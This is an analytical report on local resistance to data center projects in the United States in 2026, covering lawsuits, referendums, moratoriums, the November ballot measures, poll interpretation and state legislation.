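Opponents who lose the council vote can go to court. Their lawsuits are often about procedure, because a judge will not usually decide whether a data center is a good idea but will check whether the city held its meetings properly. If it did not, the city usually has to hold them again, so a lawsuit often delays the outcome without changing it. Suing is also expensive. The Wilmington families who sued had spent $54,000 on legal fees by mid-July 2026.

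A referendum can change the outcome, but residents first have to collect enough signatures, sometimes within weeks. Officials reject some signatures, so campaigns need to collect extra. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a rezoning needed 15,611 signatures and turned in 24,053, of which election officials accepted 21,029, according to Ballotpedia. A campaign in Janesville, Wisconsin, needed 3,915 valid signatures and had only 12 to spare (Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters in two Wisconsin cities to decide on ballot measures*).

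Councils in Ohio have tried to avoid referendums by passing data center deals as emergency legislation. An ordinary measure takes effect after 30 days, which gives residents time to petition, but an emergency measure takes effect immediately. In 2026, residents of the village of Ashville petitioned against its deal with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant on village land. The village refused to pass the petition on to election officials, arguing that the deal was an emergency measure, according to WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers* (2026).

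The court unanimously ordered the village to forward the petition. The ruling means Ohio councils have to give specific reasons for calling something an emergency (Sivaraman, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court allows Ashville referendum against data center project*). In November, about 80% of voters rejected the EdgeConneX deal, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which tracked every local data center measure on the ballot.

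A local moratorium works best if it passes before the developer has finished its paperwork. In February 2025, Bristolville 25 Developer bought industrial land in Lordstown, Ohio, where village law allowed data centers. That October, the company submitted a draft site plan for four data centers. The next day a village official replied that the council was considering a ban, and two weeks later the council passed one. The council has since replaced the ban with a moratorium, which runs through the end of 2026.

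The developer argued that the village had to apply the rules in force on the day the company submitted its plan. In October 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the company had not completed the steps required before applying for a zoning permit, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). The ruling puts Ohio towns in a strong position, since an official who hears about a project early can ask the council for a moratorium before the developer can apply. The developer's complaint is still reasonable, because the company bought land for a use the village allowed and had to finish the village's own review before it could apply.

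Many officials doubted they could ban data centers permanently. Phil Pegg, a trustee whose township was considering limits on noise and power use, told WYSU in February 2026, "We can't just ban an industry." By November, voters in several Ohio cities had banned data centers by amending their city charters. In Upper Sandusky, nearly 77% voted for a ban after Smartland Energy proposed a gas plant that would sell its power to a data center next door. The company wrote afterward that it respected the outcome, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

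Angela Huffman, a farmer who leads the watchdog group Farm Action, helped collect signatures in Upper Sandusky. She found it fairly easy because people already knew about data centers and were worried about them. Huffman says she does not oppose AI or development in general, but thinks that tax breaks and a lack of local input have favored large technology companies. She thinks there would have been less opposition with "more of a level playing field from the start".

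A community that gains the power to stop a data center may not use it. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had no zoning, so it had no say over a data center planned at an old power plant. In November its voters adopted zoning by about 40 votes, with 53% of 627 ballots in favor. DeLancey (2026), in *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*, reports that residents then asked the township trustees for a moratorium, but the trustees declined after a heated meeting on November 30.

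### What developers can do

A developer that meets resistance can offer better terms, sue, rely on state law or look for another site. State law can help a lot by overriding local review. Amazon wanted to power a data center in Hilliard, Ohio, with natural gas fuel cells, and the utility that would own them applied to the city for approval. The utility then withdrew its application because under Ohio law only the state's power siting board can approve such a project (City of Hilliard's *State law overrides local review for AWS fuel cell system in Hilliard*).

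Amazon wanted to build on about 600 acres just outside Trenton, Ohio, a city of 15,000 that planned to annex the land from two neighboring townships. Both townships voted against the annexation in August 2026, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026), and Trenton withdrew its request in September. Meanwhile, residents had collected more than twice the signatures needed to put a citywide data center ban on the ballot. The city council refused to put the ban to a vote until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered it to, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

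Trenton voters approved the ban in November. It blocks the annexation plan and puts another data center, already under construction, in doubt (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*). But Amazon may go through the townships instead, and one of them, Madison Township, does not control its own zoning (Halloran, 2026, *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center. What's next?*). Its trustees may have no power to reject the data center, although they could reject the annexation.

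Developers also give up. In Pekin, Illinois, a developer ended its contract for a farm site in May 2026, which the city attorney called "a stake in the heart" of the project (NPR Illinois, *Data center is no longer on Pekin's plate*, 2026). In October, after local opposition, Amazon abandoned a $427 million plan for a data center on George Washington University's Virginia campus and pledged 25 acres and $5 million for local needs (Chowdhury, *Amazon walks away from $427 million Virginia data center deal*, 2026).

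### Wilmington, Ohio: two projects and one referendum

Wilmington has had two data center proposals, which are easy to confuse because the sites are close together and the disputes overlapped.

| | Amazon's project | The second project |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 471 acres | About 546 acres, in four parcels |
| Announced cost | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Main tool residents used | Lawsuits over public notice and procedure | Referendum |
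| Status in late November 2026 | City has approved a plan; appeals pending | Deal reportedly dead; rezoning overturned |

Amazon expects its data center to create at least 100 jobs with a payroll of $8 million, or about $80,000 per job. The Clinton County Port Authority says the project will bring in more than $1 million a year in new tax revenue. It also says the center can use outside air for cooling about 97% of the year, according to AM 570 The Answer's *Data center ban proposal closer to reaching November election*. The remaining 3% is about 260 hours, probably the hottest of the year, when water matters most.

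In return, Amazon asked for a 30-year property tax abatement, with some payments in place of the tax (WYSU's *Amazon proposes $4B data center in Wilmington, seeks tax abatement* (2025)). The promised $1 million a year is 0.025% of the $4 billion cost. At that rate, the owner of a $250,000 house would pay about $63 a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of the $4 billion would probably go to servers and other equipment that a property tax on land and buildings does not cover, but it helps explain why residents were unimpressed.

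The city had already rezoned Amazon's land when the council voted 5–2 in February 2026 to rezone four more parcels for a second project. WHIO reports that the land was for Ardent Technologies. County planners had advised the council to wait because they still had questions about Amazon's data center and its effects on nearby land. According to WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*, a shop owner whose business dates from 1909 spoke in favor, saying that his sales were declining and the rezoning could help. A local group, Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development, then gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot.

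In March the city's planning commission discussed Amazon's site plan at a special meeting where the public could not speak. In May residents sued in federal court, arguing that the city had not given proper notice of its zoning changes. In July the court ordered the city to redo three ordinances before deciding on the site plan. The ordinances covered the rezoning, generator noise and whether data centers were a permitted use. The court also told the planning commission to let people comment and present expert testimony.

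The residents got their new hearing, but the council approved the rezoning again, this time unanimously and as an emergency measure, which makes a referendum harder. Another resident, Rachel Brooks, sued over the emergency clause, saying she had found "nothing concrete" to justify it. A judge paused the rezoning for seven days, according to WCPO's *Resident sues Wilmington over emergency legislation tied to Amazon data center rezoning*. If her suit succeeds, the rezoning could go to voters in 2027. Residents had proposed a separate measure to restrict data centers in the city, but in September the Ohio Supreme Court kept it off the ballot (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

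On November 3, voters overturned the four rezonings for the second project, with about 80% in favor. That project's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so the vote stopped no active plan, but it prevented another developer from taking over land already zoned for industry. By the end of the month, the city had approved a plan for Amazon's data center and was considering a 20-year agreement to reserve water and sewer capacity for it. Shakur (2026) reports in *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center* that Amazon would have to build infrastructure that the city would then own.

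The two projects fared differently mostly because of how the council passed the rezonings. Residents could force a vote on the February rezonings but not on Amazon's, because the council had called Amazon's an emergency. Brooks said that one councilman had asked his constituents about Amazon's data center and found that 81% did not want it. That count was informal, but the share is nearly the same as the vote against the second project.

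### Removing the officials: Piqua and Festus

In November 2025, city commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, approved a data center for Meta. A year later, voters recalled three of them, including the mayor and vice-mayor, and voted about two to one to ban data centers.

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta plans to spend $1 billion on a data center in a city of 20,000 people, and that the center could use up to 1.4 gigawatts. That is about $700,000 per megawatt, compared with about $10 million for a proposed data center in Janesville. The $1 billion therefore probably covers just a first stage, or the buildings without the computers.

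The project may survive both votes. Whether the ban applies to it probably depends on how far Meta had gone in getting its permits. In the Lordstown case, the Ohio Supreme Court indicated that the village might have had to act on the plan if the developer had completed every step needed to apply for a permit. New commissioners can refuse further help, but the city could face an expensive lawsuit if they try to revoke an approval that Meta has already relied on.

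In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out every incumbent council member up for election, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center, according to *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026). Jefferson County, which includes Festus, voted overwhelmingly Republican in 2024. As in Piqua, replacing the officials did not by itself cancel what they had approved.

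Officials who support data centers have also faced violence. That same week, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who had backed a project, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

### Changing the rules for next time: Port Washington

In Port Washington, Wisconsin, Vantage Data Centers is building a $15 billion campus that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. It covers 670 acres and will need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts. The dispute there was mainly about a tax incremental district, which works roughly like this:

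1. Vantage spends an estimated $175 million on water mains, sewers, roads and power infrastructure.
2. The campus raises the value of the land, so the district produces more property tax.
3. The city uses the additional tax to pay Vantage back, for up to 20 years.

If the additional tax came to $17.5 million a year (an invented figure), repayment would take ten years, and schools and other public services would not get that money until it was complete.

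Mayor Ted Neitzke argued that Vantage was taking the risk, because the city would owe it nothing if the project failed. Resident Scott Lone called the arrangement "corporate welfare" that would divert money from schools, roads and the fire department. Both have a point. The city is well protected if the data center fails, but if it succeeds, residents will have to wait for much of the tax revenue that is supposed to be the project's main benefit.

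A group called Great Lakes Neighbors United sued over the district and organized a petition. In April 2026, voters decided by about two to one that the city must get their approval before creating any district with a starting value or project costs above $10 million. The requirement came too late to affect the Vantage campus, but it also covers factories and other large developments. Business groups had sued because they feared it would set a dangerous precedent. A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might not stand, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

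The day after the November election, Vantage and other developers joined a "good actor pledge" to operate openly, invest in their communities and not drain local power and water supplies.

### A developer that may not need permission: Ypsilanti Township

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal research center, want to build a data center in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan. Residents have protested at town halls, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who visited the area at the end of his campaign, supports a local moratorium, according to Ruddock. The dispute was unresolved in early November 2026.

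A moratorium might not help much because local zoning often does not bind public universities or federal agencies. The township may have no rezoning to refuse, and residents may have no ordinance to overturn. Residents can still pressure the university and state and federal politicians. The usual complaint that a private company profits at the town's expense is also weaker here, although the noise and the demand for power would be much the same.

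### Towns that say yes

Some towns, such as Quincy, Washington, accept data centers willingly. In November 2026, Harwood, North Dakota, a town of 940 people, was the only place where the side seeking restrictions lost. About 75% of its 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved a large industrial project. The rule would have applied to data centers, but the ballot did not mention them. The vote is stronger evidence of opposition to added procedure than of support for a data center.

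Towns willing to host a data center are probably more common than they seem from the news, because uncontested projects rarely get much coverage. A developer looking for a site might learn more from towns where the council approved a data center and nobody started a petition, but no one seems to keep a list of such towns.

### How much has opposition stopped?

The National Security Institute says more than $100 billion in data center projects have been stalled or blocked. It doesn't name the tracker behind that figure, the period covered or what counts as "stalled", so readers can't check the figure or tell how much of the total is permanently lost.

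If the figure is about right, it is large but not crippling. Companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, so they spend that much in about six weeks. A few very large projects can also make up most of a dollar total. Seven campuses the size of Port Washington's would together cost more than $100 billion.

It is also hard to say which projects opposition has stopped. The developer of a data center in Great Falls, Montana, left because it could not get power in time, according to The Electric's *Proposed data center project off* (2025). Janney's *Developer pulls out of massive Charles City County data center* (2025) reports that another developer withdrew from the Virginia county after residents objected, but gave the site's readiness as its reason. A company may give a technical reason rather than admit that residents beat it, and opponents may claim credit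 for stopping a project that was failing anyway.

| Project | Announced cost | Why it is hard to count |
|---|---|---|
| Great Falls, Montana | $1 billion to $1.5 billion | The developer left over the timing of its power supply |
| Charles City County, Virginia | – | Residents objected, but the developer gave another reason |
| Wilmington, second project | $6 billion | The deal reportedly collapsed before the vote |
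| Wilmington, Amazon | $4 billion | A court order delayed it, but the city later approved a plan |
| Trenton, Amazon | – | Amazon may build just outside the city |

All five projects would count as blocked or delayed under a broad definition, and the three with announced costs total at least $11 billion. If the count included only projects that opposition clearly ended, it might be zero.

Even a careful count would miss projects that developers never propose because they expect a fight. South Bloomfield no longer has any industrial land, so it may never receive a data center application to reject.

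## The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local ballot measures on data centers. In all but one, they chose the outcome that limits or blocks data centers. Democrats who had campaigned against the data center boom also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. The local results are clear, but it is much less clear whether data centers decided any race for office.

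### Why the counts differ

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count, in which the side favoring restrictions won 40 of 41 measures. Lundry, who built a tracker for the measures, counted 46 wins in 47. Sorting both lists into the same categories shows roughly where Lundry's six extra measures come from.

| Type of measure | Ballotpedia's count | Lundry's count | Restricting side's average share of the vote |
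|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centers | 9 | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project or site | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Full bans | 5 | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 | 7 | 74% |
| Partial bans, mostly on centers above 25 megawatts | 12 | 14 | 71% |
| New procedures for approving large projects | 5 | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | 1 | 87% |
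| Total | 41 | 47 | – |

Four of the six seem to be Maine moratoriums. Maine's secretary of state doesn't report local questions, so anyone counting them has to ask each town, according to Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A small town's vote is therefore easy to miss. The tracker was still growing after the election, and listed 45 measures when Rogelberg (2026) cited it on November 7 in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*.

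Ballotpedia also lists six measures from earlier in 2026, and the restricting side won all of them. Adding these to Ballotpedia's November total gives 46 of 47 too, but the match is a coincidence because the tracker's November count excludes earlier votes.

The two lists also classify bans differently. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, while Ballotpedia counts three because it treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. Both totals count individual measures, so Wilmington, whose voters decided four rezonings on the same day, is counted four times.

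None of this changes the overall result, since every measure that is on only one list went the same way.

### Which measures won by the most

Across all 47 measures, the restricting side won about 190,000 of roughly 260,000 votes, or 73%. Its median result was 77%. The median counts a village and a city equally, while the overall share gives more weight to places with more voters, some of which had close results. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, a public-vote requirement for large developments passed with 55%. Other large places were as lopsided as the villages. Morgan County, Illinois, voted 88% for restriction, with more than 10,000 ballots cast. Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000, voted 83% to lock in a ban, with some ballots still uncounted when Lundry wrote.

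Voters almost always opposed data centers, whether that meant voting "yes" or "no", so habit alone doesn't explain the results. In 13 of the measures, a "yes" would have allowed or endorsed a data center, and "no" won all 13. In the other 34, a "yes" meant restriction, and "yes" won 33.

Full bans averaged 78% of the vote and partial bans 71%, even though partial bans are less restrictive. A limit of 25 megawatts, for example, still allows a data center that uses as much power as 25,000 households. The tracker listed only four full bans, all in different places, so the gap may just reflect which towns voted on which kind of ban. But the results give no sign that voters wanted a compromise.

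Lundry also argues that it mattered whether the ballot used the words "data center". The restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used them and 64% in the nine that did not. But those nine include the five measures on procedures, which averaged 51%. For all nine to average 64%, the other four must have averaged about 80%:

(9 × 64 − 5 × 51) / 4 ≈ 80

Those four are probably the Wilmington rezonings, which about 80% of voters rejected. If so, ballots that left out the words but concerned a specific piece of land did slightly better than ballots that used them. People in Wilmington knew what the land was for even without the words on the ballot. The low average comes from asking voters about a procedure, and the missing words probably had little effect of their own.

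It is understandably harder to persuade voters to support procedures, because they don't guarantee that any project will be stopped and often cover more than data centers. Grove City's rule applies to any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, which could include a factory that residents would welcome.

### Why Harwood voted no

Harwood, North Dakota, also voted on a procedure. Its measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing, more disclosure to the public, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. It lost by 325 votes to 105, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

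The town already has a data center on the way from the developer Applied Digital. In September 2025 the city council rezoned 320 acres for the project, weeks after residents first heard of it. Rogelberg reports that the mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company that July. Applied Digital says it held town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law required.

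Residents who felt blindsided wrote the measure, but it would not have affected the project's two existing buildings. Voters therefore had little to gain by voting yes out of anger at those buildings, and no need to vote no to protect them.

Hankey opposed the measure, arguing that it would affect other businesses and be "financially burdensome to a city our size". The regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, who led the effort for the measure, complains that a rewritten ballot summary made it sound more burdensome. He says he would probably have voted no himself if he had known only the summary.

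The head of the North Dakota League of Cities has a simpler explanation: residents got to decide how to handle development and did so.

Harwood's result can't be entirely due to the type of measure, because the other four procedural measures all passed, averaging 57% of the vote to Harwood's 24%. The mayor's warning about costs probably explains some of the difference, since paying outside experts is a much bigger burden for a town of under 1,000 people than for a city. But with 430 votes and several possible causes, nobody can say how much each one mattered.

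Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote in December on prohibiting data centers, which would be a better test of opinion in the state. Clarksville, Arkansas, was also due to vote on bonds for two data center projects.

### Do the votes confirm the October poll?

The restricting side's 73% is almost the same as the 72% who opposed a local data center in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll. The match is partly luck, because the poll and the votes differ in at least three ways, and those differences do not all shift the result in the same direction.

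The votes took place mostly where people were already fighting over data centers. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). People tend to collect signatures where neighbors are angry and the petition has a good chance, so these voters should be more opposed to data centers than the country as a whole. The ten advisory votes came closest to the poll's question, and the side favoring restrictions averaged 81% in them, nine points more than in the poll. Much of that gap may come from where the votes took place.

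The people who voted also differ from the adults Ipsos interviewed, about a fifth of whom were not registered to vote. A large national survey of actual voters found 76% opposed to a local data center, four points more than in the October poll.

| | October poll, all adults | November survey, voters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 72% | 76% |
| Democrats | 81% | 87% |
| Independents | 76% | 78% |
| Republicans | 58% | 62% |

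Opposition was higher in all three groups, so a more Democratic electorate can't fully explain the rise. It may explain part of it, because Democrats oppose data centers most and 2026 was a very good year for them. Voters may also follow local disputes more closely than nonvoters, and by November they had seen more advertising against data centers. A small difference in wording could also produce a gap of this size.

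The third difference is that voters were deciding specific questions, which could push the result either way. Someone who told Ipsos that she supported a data center in her community might still vote against a particular deal or for a limit of 25 megawatts, while an opponent of data centers might vote against a new procedure that could also drive away a factory. Among the types with more than one measure, the restricting side's average ranged from 51% for procedures to 81% for advisory votes, so the overall figure depends a lot on which questions were on the ballot. With more procedural measures, it would have been lower even if everyone's opinion of data centers had been the same.

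The votes are therefore good evidence for the poll's general finding, that a large majority of people do not want a data center nearby, but they can't confirm the exact figure. They also show that opposition in these places persisted when people had to consider lost tax revenue and make a real decision. A poll can't show this, because people can tell a pollster they oppose something without facing any consequences.

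The November votes provide almost no evidence about the poll's other main result, the 66% who oppose building data centers in the country as a whole, because that question wasn't on any ballot. Opinions on national and local construction can differ widely. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

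### One exit poll, reported several times

NBC News and CBS News both reported 76% in their exit polls, and the Associated Press reported about three-quarters. According to Verasight (2026), which supplied many of the interviews, all three organizations used the same survey, the Voter Poll by the research firm SSRS, as did ABC News, CNN, Fox News and MS NOW.

"Exit poll" is a loose name for the Election Day Voter Poll. SSRS contacted likely voters just before the election by mail, text, email, phone and online, and later asked those who had not yet voted what they ended up doing. In some states it added traditional interviews outside polling places, as ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) explains. Verasight alone conducted 52,414 interviews with registered voters in the 11 days before the election. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey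 of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states.

With a sample that large, sampling error is small. SSRS also weighted the results to match the actual vote, which corrects for reaching too many supporters of one party. But weighting doesn't correct for the effects of question wording, and neither does having seven news organizations report the same answers.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a local data center, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The link between opposing data centers and voting Democratic therefore doesn't show that one caused the other.

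### How many voters cared?

NBC News reported that 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been at least a major factor in how they voted for Congress, including 23% who called them "crucial". In other surveys, almost nobody ranked data centers first. The results below differ mainly because pollsters asked different questions. The pollster TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, and OpenAI paid for the survey.

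| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, half of the sample | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, other half | Candidates' positions influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| TrueDot, full sample | Data centers were the most important issue | 3% |
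| NBC News poll, before the election | AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

The NBC question let voters rate any number of issues as crucial or major factors. In the same survey, 90% gave such a rating to government corruption, 89% to the cost of living, 74% to the war in Iran and 73% to immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI and data centers, these figures total 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. A voter might call an issue a major factor because she cared about it, even if it made no difference to her vote.

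The result also depends on what people thought they were rating. Reports of NBC's result refer to "AI and data centers", while CBS News refers to "AI data centers". If the question named both, someone worried about losing her job to AI but with no opinion about data centers could reasonably have called the two together a major factor.

TrueDot's experiment is the best evidence on how much the wording matters. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. The sponsor, OpenAI, can't explain the 24-point gap because it was the same for both halves, though it would presumably like data centers to seem unimportant to voters. NBC asked its question in the first way and got a similar 56%, which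 probably includes many people who would have said "no influence" if NBC had first asked whether there was any.

Questions that allow only one answer, by contrast, can understate concern about data centers. A voter who names the cost of living may be thinking partly of an electricity bill that she blames on data centers, but her answer isn't counted as a concern about them. Cygnal's 1% is an example. Voters in the same survey placed AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

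The most reasonable estimate is probably that a third of voters took data centers into account at all. Even that estimate relies on what voters said about their own motives, which people are not especially good at judging.

### The races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Data centers were most prominent as an issue in states where companies are building many of them. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

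In Texas, Gina Hinojosa blamed Governor Greg Abbott for the speed of the buildout and promised a moratorium. But on September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, according to Stanciuc. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The new agriculture commissioner, the first Democrat in that job in 40 years, has said he wants to help communities fight projects. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters connected the tax breaks to school closures, because the officials who said there was no money for schools were "also giving billions to data centers".

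Ohio's Senate race was the most direct test of the issue. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centers central to his campaign and ran ads calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". An August memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Trapnell reports that an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Brown won by about five points, and Amy Acton, also a Democrat, won the governor's race.

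Data centers would have had to move about 2.5% of voters from Husted to Brown to decide a race with a five-point margin. If a third of Ohio voters took the issue into account, as in TrueDot's national survey, about one in 13 of them would have had to switch, which seems possible. But if only the 3% who put data centers first could have switched, nearly all of them would have had to be former Husted supporters, which is very unlikely. The polls can't show which case is closer to the truth, because pollsters didn't ask people how they would have voted if nobody had mentioned data centers.

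The issue had already come up in Georgia's Public Service Commission elections in November 2025, which Democrats won. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, saw those races and the governor's races in Virginia and New Jersey as an early sign that AI's infrastructure could matter in 2026.

Electricity bills are a more likely explanation than hostility to data centers. That same month, Harvard's national survey found that more people supported a local data center than opposed one. A utility commission is also the one elected body whose main job is to set power rates, so voting in its races was an obvious way for people to protest their bills, whatever they blamed for the increase.

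### A data center election or a cost-of-living election?

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centers "one of the top issues" of the election. The libertarian magazine Reason, which supports data centers, agrees that this was a data center election. It argues that even 3% of voters naming them as the top issue is a lot, because almost nobody would have in 2024. It also argues that worry about data centers is largely worry about electricity prices, and that Trump's unusual enthusiasm for them hurt his party.

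Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts make a similar case in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In their August survey, 65% of adults opposed a local data center, including 52% of Republicans. They argue that the Republican Party may have lost votes because of its ties to an unpopular AI industry. That is plausible, but the survey measures opinions of data centers, not their effect on votes, and the CBS result shows that a Republican can oppose a data center and still vote Republican.

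The clean energy group Climate Power commissioned a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage over Republicans on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group has an interest in the result, and a party can have a large advantage on an issue that decides few votes.

Lundry calls this an affordability election and disagrees that data centers were the main issue. Inflation had been the top issue in YouGov's polls since 2022, and on the eve of the election it led jobs and the economy by 19 points. CBS News (2026) also concludes that economic issues hurt Republicans, after helping Trump win in 2024. On this view, a data center is the one part of the cost of living that people can see and vote against, since they can't hold a referendum on grocery prices.

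The size of the Democratic victory supports this. Bonatesta reports that by November 5 Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and taken majorities from Republicans in chambers from Arizona to New Hampshire, while Republicans had not added members in any chamber. New Hampshire is not a major data center market. A swing that large across the whole country needs a national cause, and the economy and an unpopular president are much more likely causes than a dispute over land use. Data centers could still have added a point or two in places such as Ohio.

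The advertising evidence also casts some doubt on the claim that data centers decided races. Democrats whose ads focused on data centers tended to do worse than those whose ads did not, according to an analysis cited by *Reason*. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly. *Reason* suggests that nearly every candidate was against data centers by then, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out. Democrats may also have used these ads most in states and districts that were already difficult for them, and a raw comparison can't show whether the message or the difficulty of the race explains the weaker results.

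But the cost of living doesn't explain everything either. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, higher electricity bills were the most common answer, but only 23% chose them. AI harms and strain on the grid got 15% each, and water use got 13%. More voters said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28%) than by the data centers themselves (23%). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a *Newsweek* panel that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt the world was moving faster and "less and less in their control", Mills reports.

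The two sides of this argument disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both think that voters connect data centers with high bills. The cost of living was probably the main cause of the Democratic victory, with data centers helping Democrats somewhat. Data centers may have tipped a close race, but no one has identified one where they clearly did. Their role in the local votes is much less in doubt, because most of those ballots asked only about data centers.

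### Did pro-AI money make a difference?

Campaign money from the AI industry and its investors had no visible effect on the ballot measures. Build American AI, the best-funded group on the industry's side, started its August campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Those three states had 25 of the 41 measures on Ballotpedia's list, and supporters of restrictions won all 25. The only successful campaign against a measure was in Harwood, where the mayor, some residents and a chamber of commerce ran it themselves.

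The industry's advertising did not reverse the trend in national opinion either. Opposition to a nearby data center rose nine points in the POLITICO Poll between July and October, while the ads were running. It might have risen faster without them, and critics were spending far more than the industry.

The effect on candidates is harder to judge. Leading the Future, Build American AI's allied super PAC, backs candidates for their views on regulating AI, so their wins can't be counted as wins for data centers. Such groups can also improve their record by backing likely winners. A fair test would compare the super PAC's candidates with similar ones in similar districts who got no support from it.

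## What state governments and Washington have done

By early December 2026, the executive branches of New York, Texas and Oregon had paused state approvals for at least some new data centers. State legislatures have mostly passed milder rules, especially about who pays for electricity, and Congress has not yet passed a data center law.

Until recently, many states competed for data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reports that about 32% of the data center bills he reviewed in mid-2025 would have created or increased incentives. Among the 473 bills in his 2026 review, the share was 11%. (He tracks legislation for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group.)

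By the end of July, states had enacted or adopted 47 of those 473 bills and resolutions, about one in ten. Of the 47, 16 imposed new regulations, nine cut back incentives and 12 called for a study or data collection. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026) lists only 30 laws in 16 states, at least partly because it covers only laws from 2026, while Bernard includes resolutions and some sessions that began in 2025.

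### The main kinds of state action

| Type | How it works | How many states |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The state stops issuing approvals that a data center needs | 3 have one in force; legislators in 15 have proposed one |
| Cutting tax breaks | Data centers pay more of the tax on their equipment or electricity | 38 offer tax breaks; legislators in at least 28 proposed changes in 2026 |
| Large-load rules | Very big electricity customers pay the costs they cause | At least 11 have enacted laws since 2025 |
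| Siting, water and disclosure rules | Developers must meet local standards, report their water use or make agreements public | No full count; Florida and Nebraska enacted laws in 2026 |

Most of these counts come from the North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memo for lawmakers. The large-load figure also includes states named in McWard's *Data Centers* (2026), a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures. The true number is probably higher, since neither source is presented as a complete list of laws.

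A state moratorium usually works by pausing permits. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul's July 14 order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers with a peak demand above 50 megawatts. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold. That bill originally called for a three-year pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

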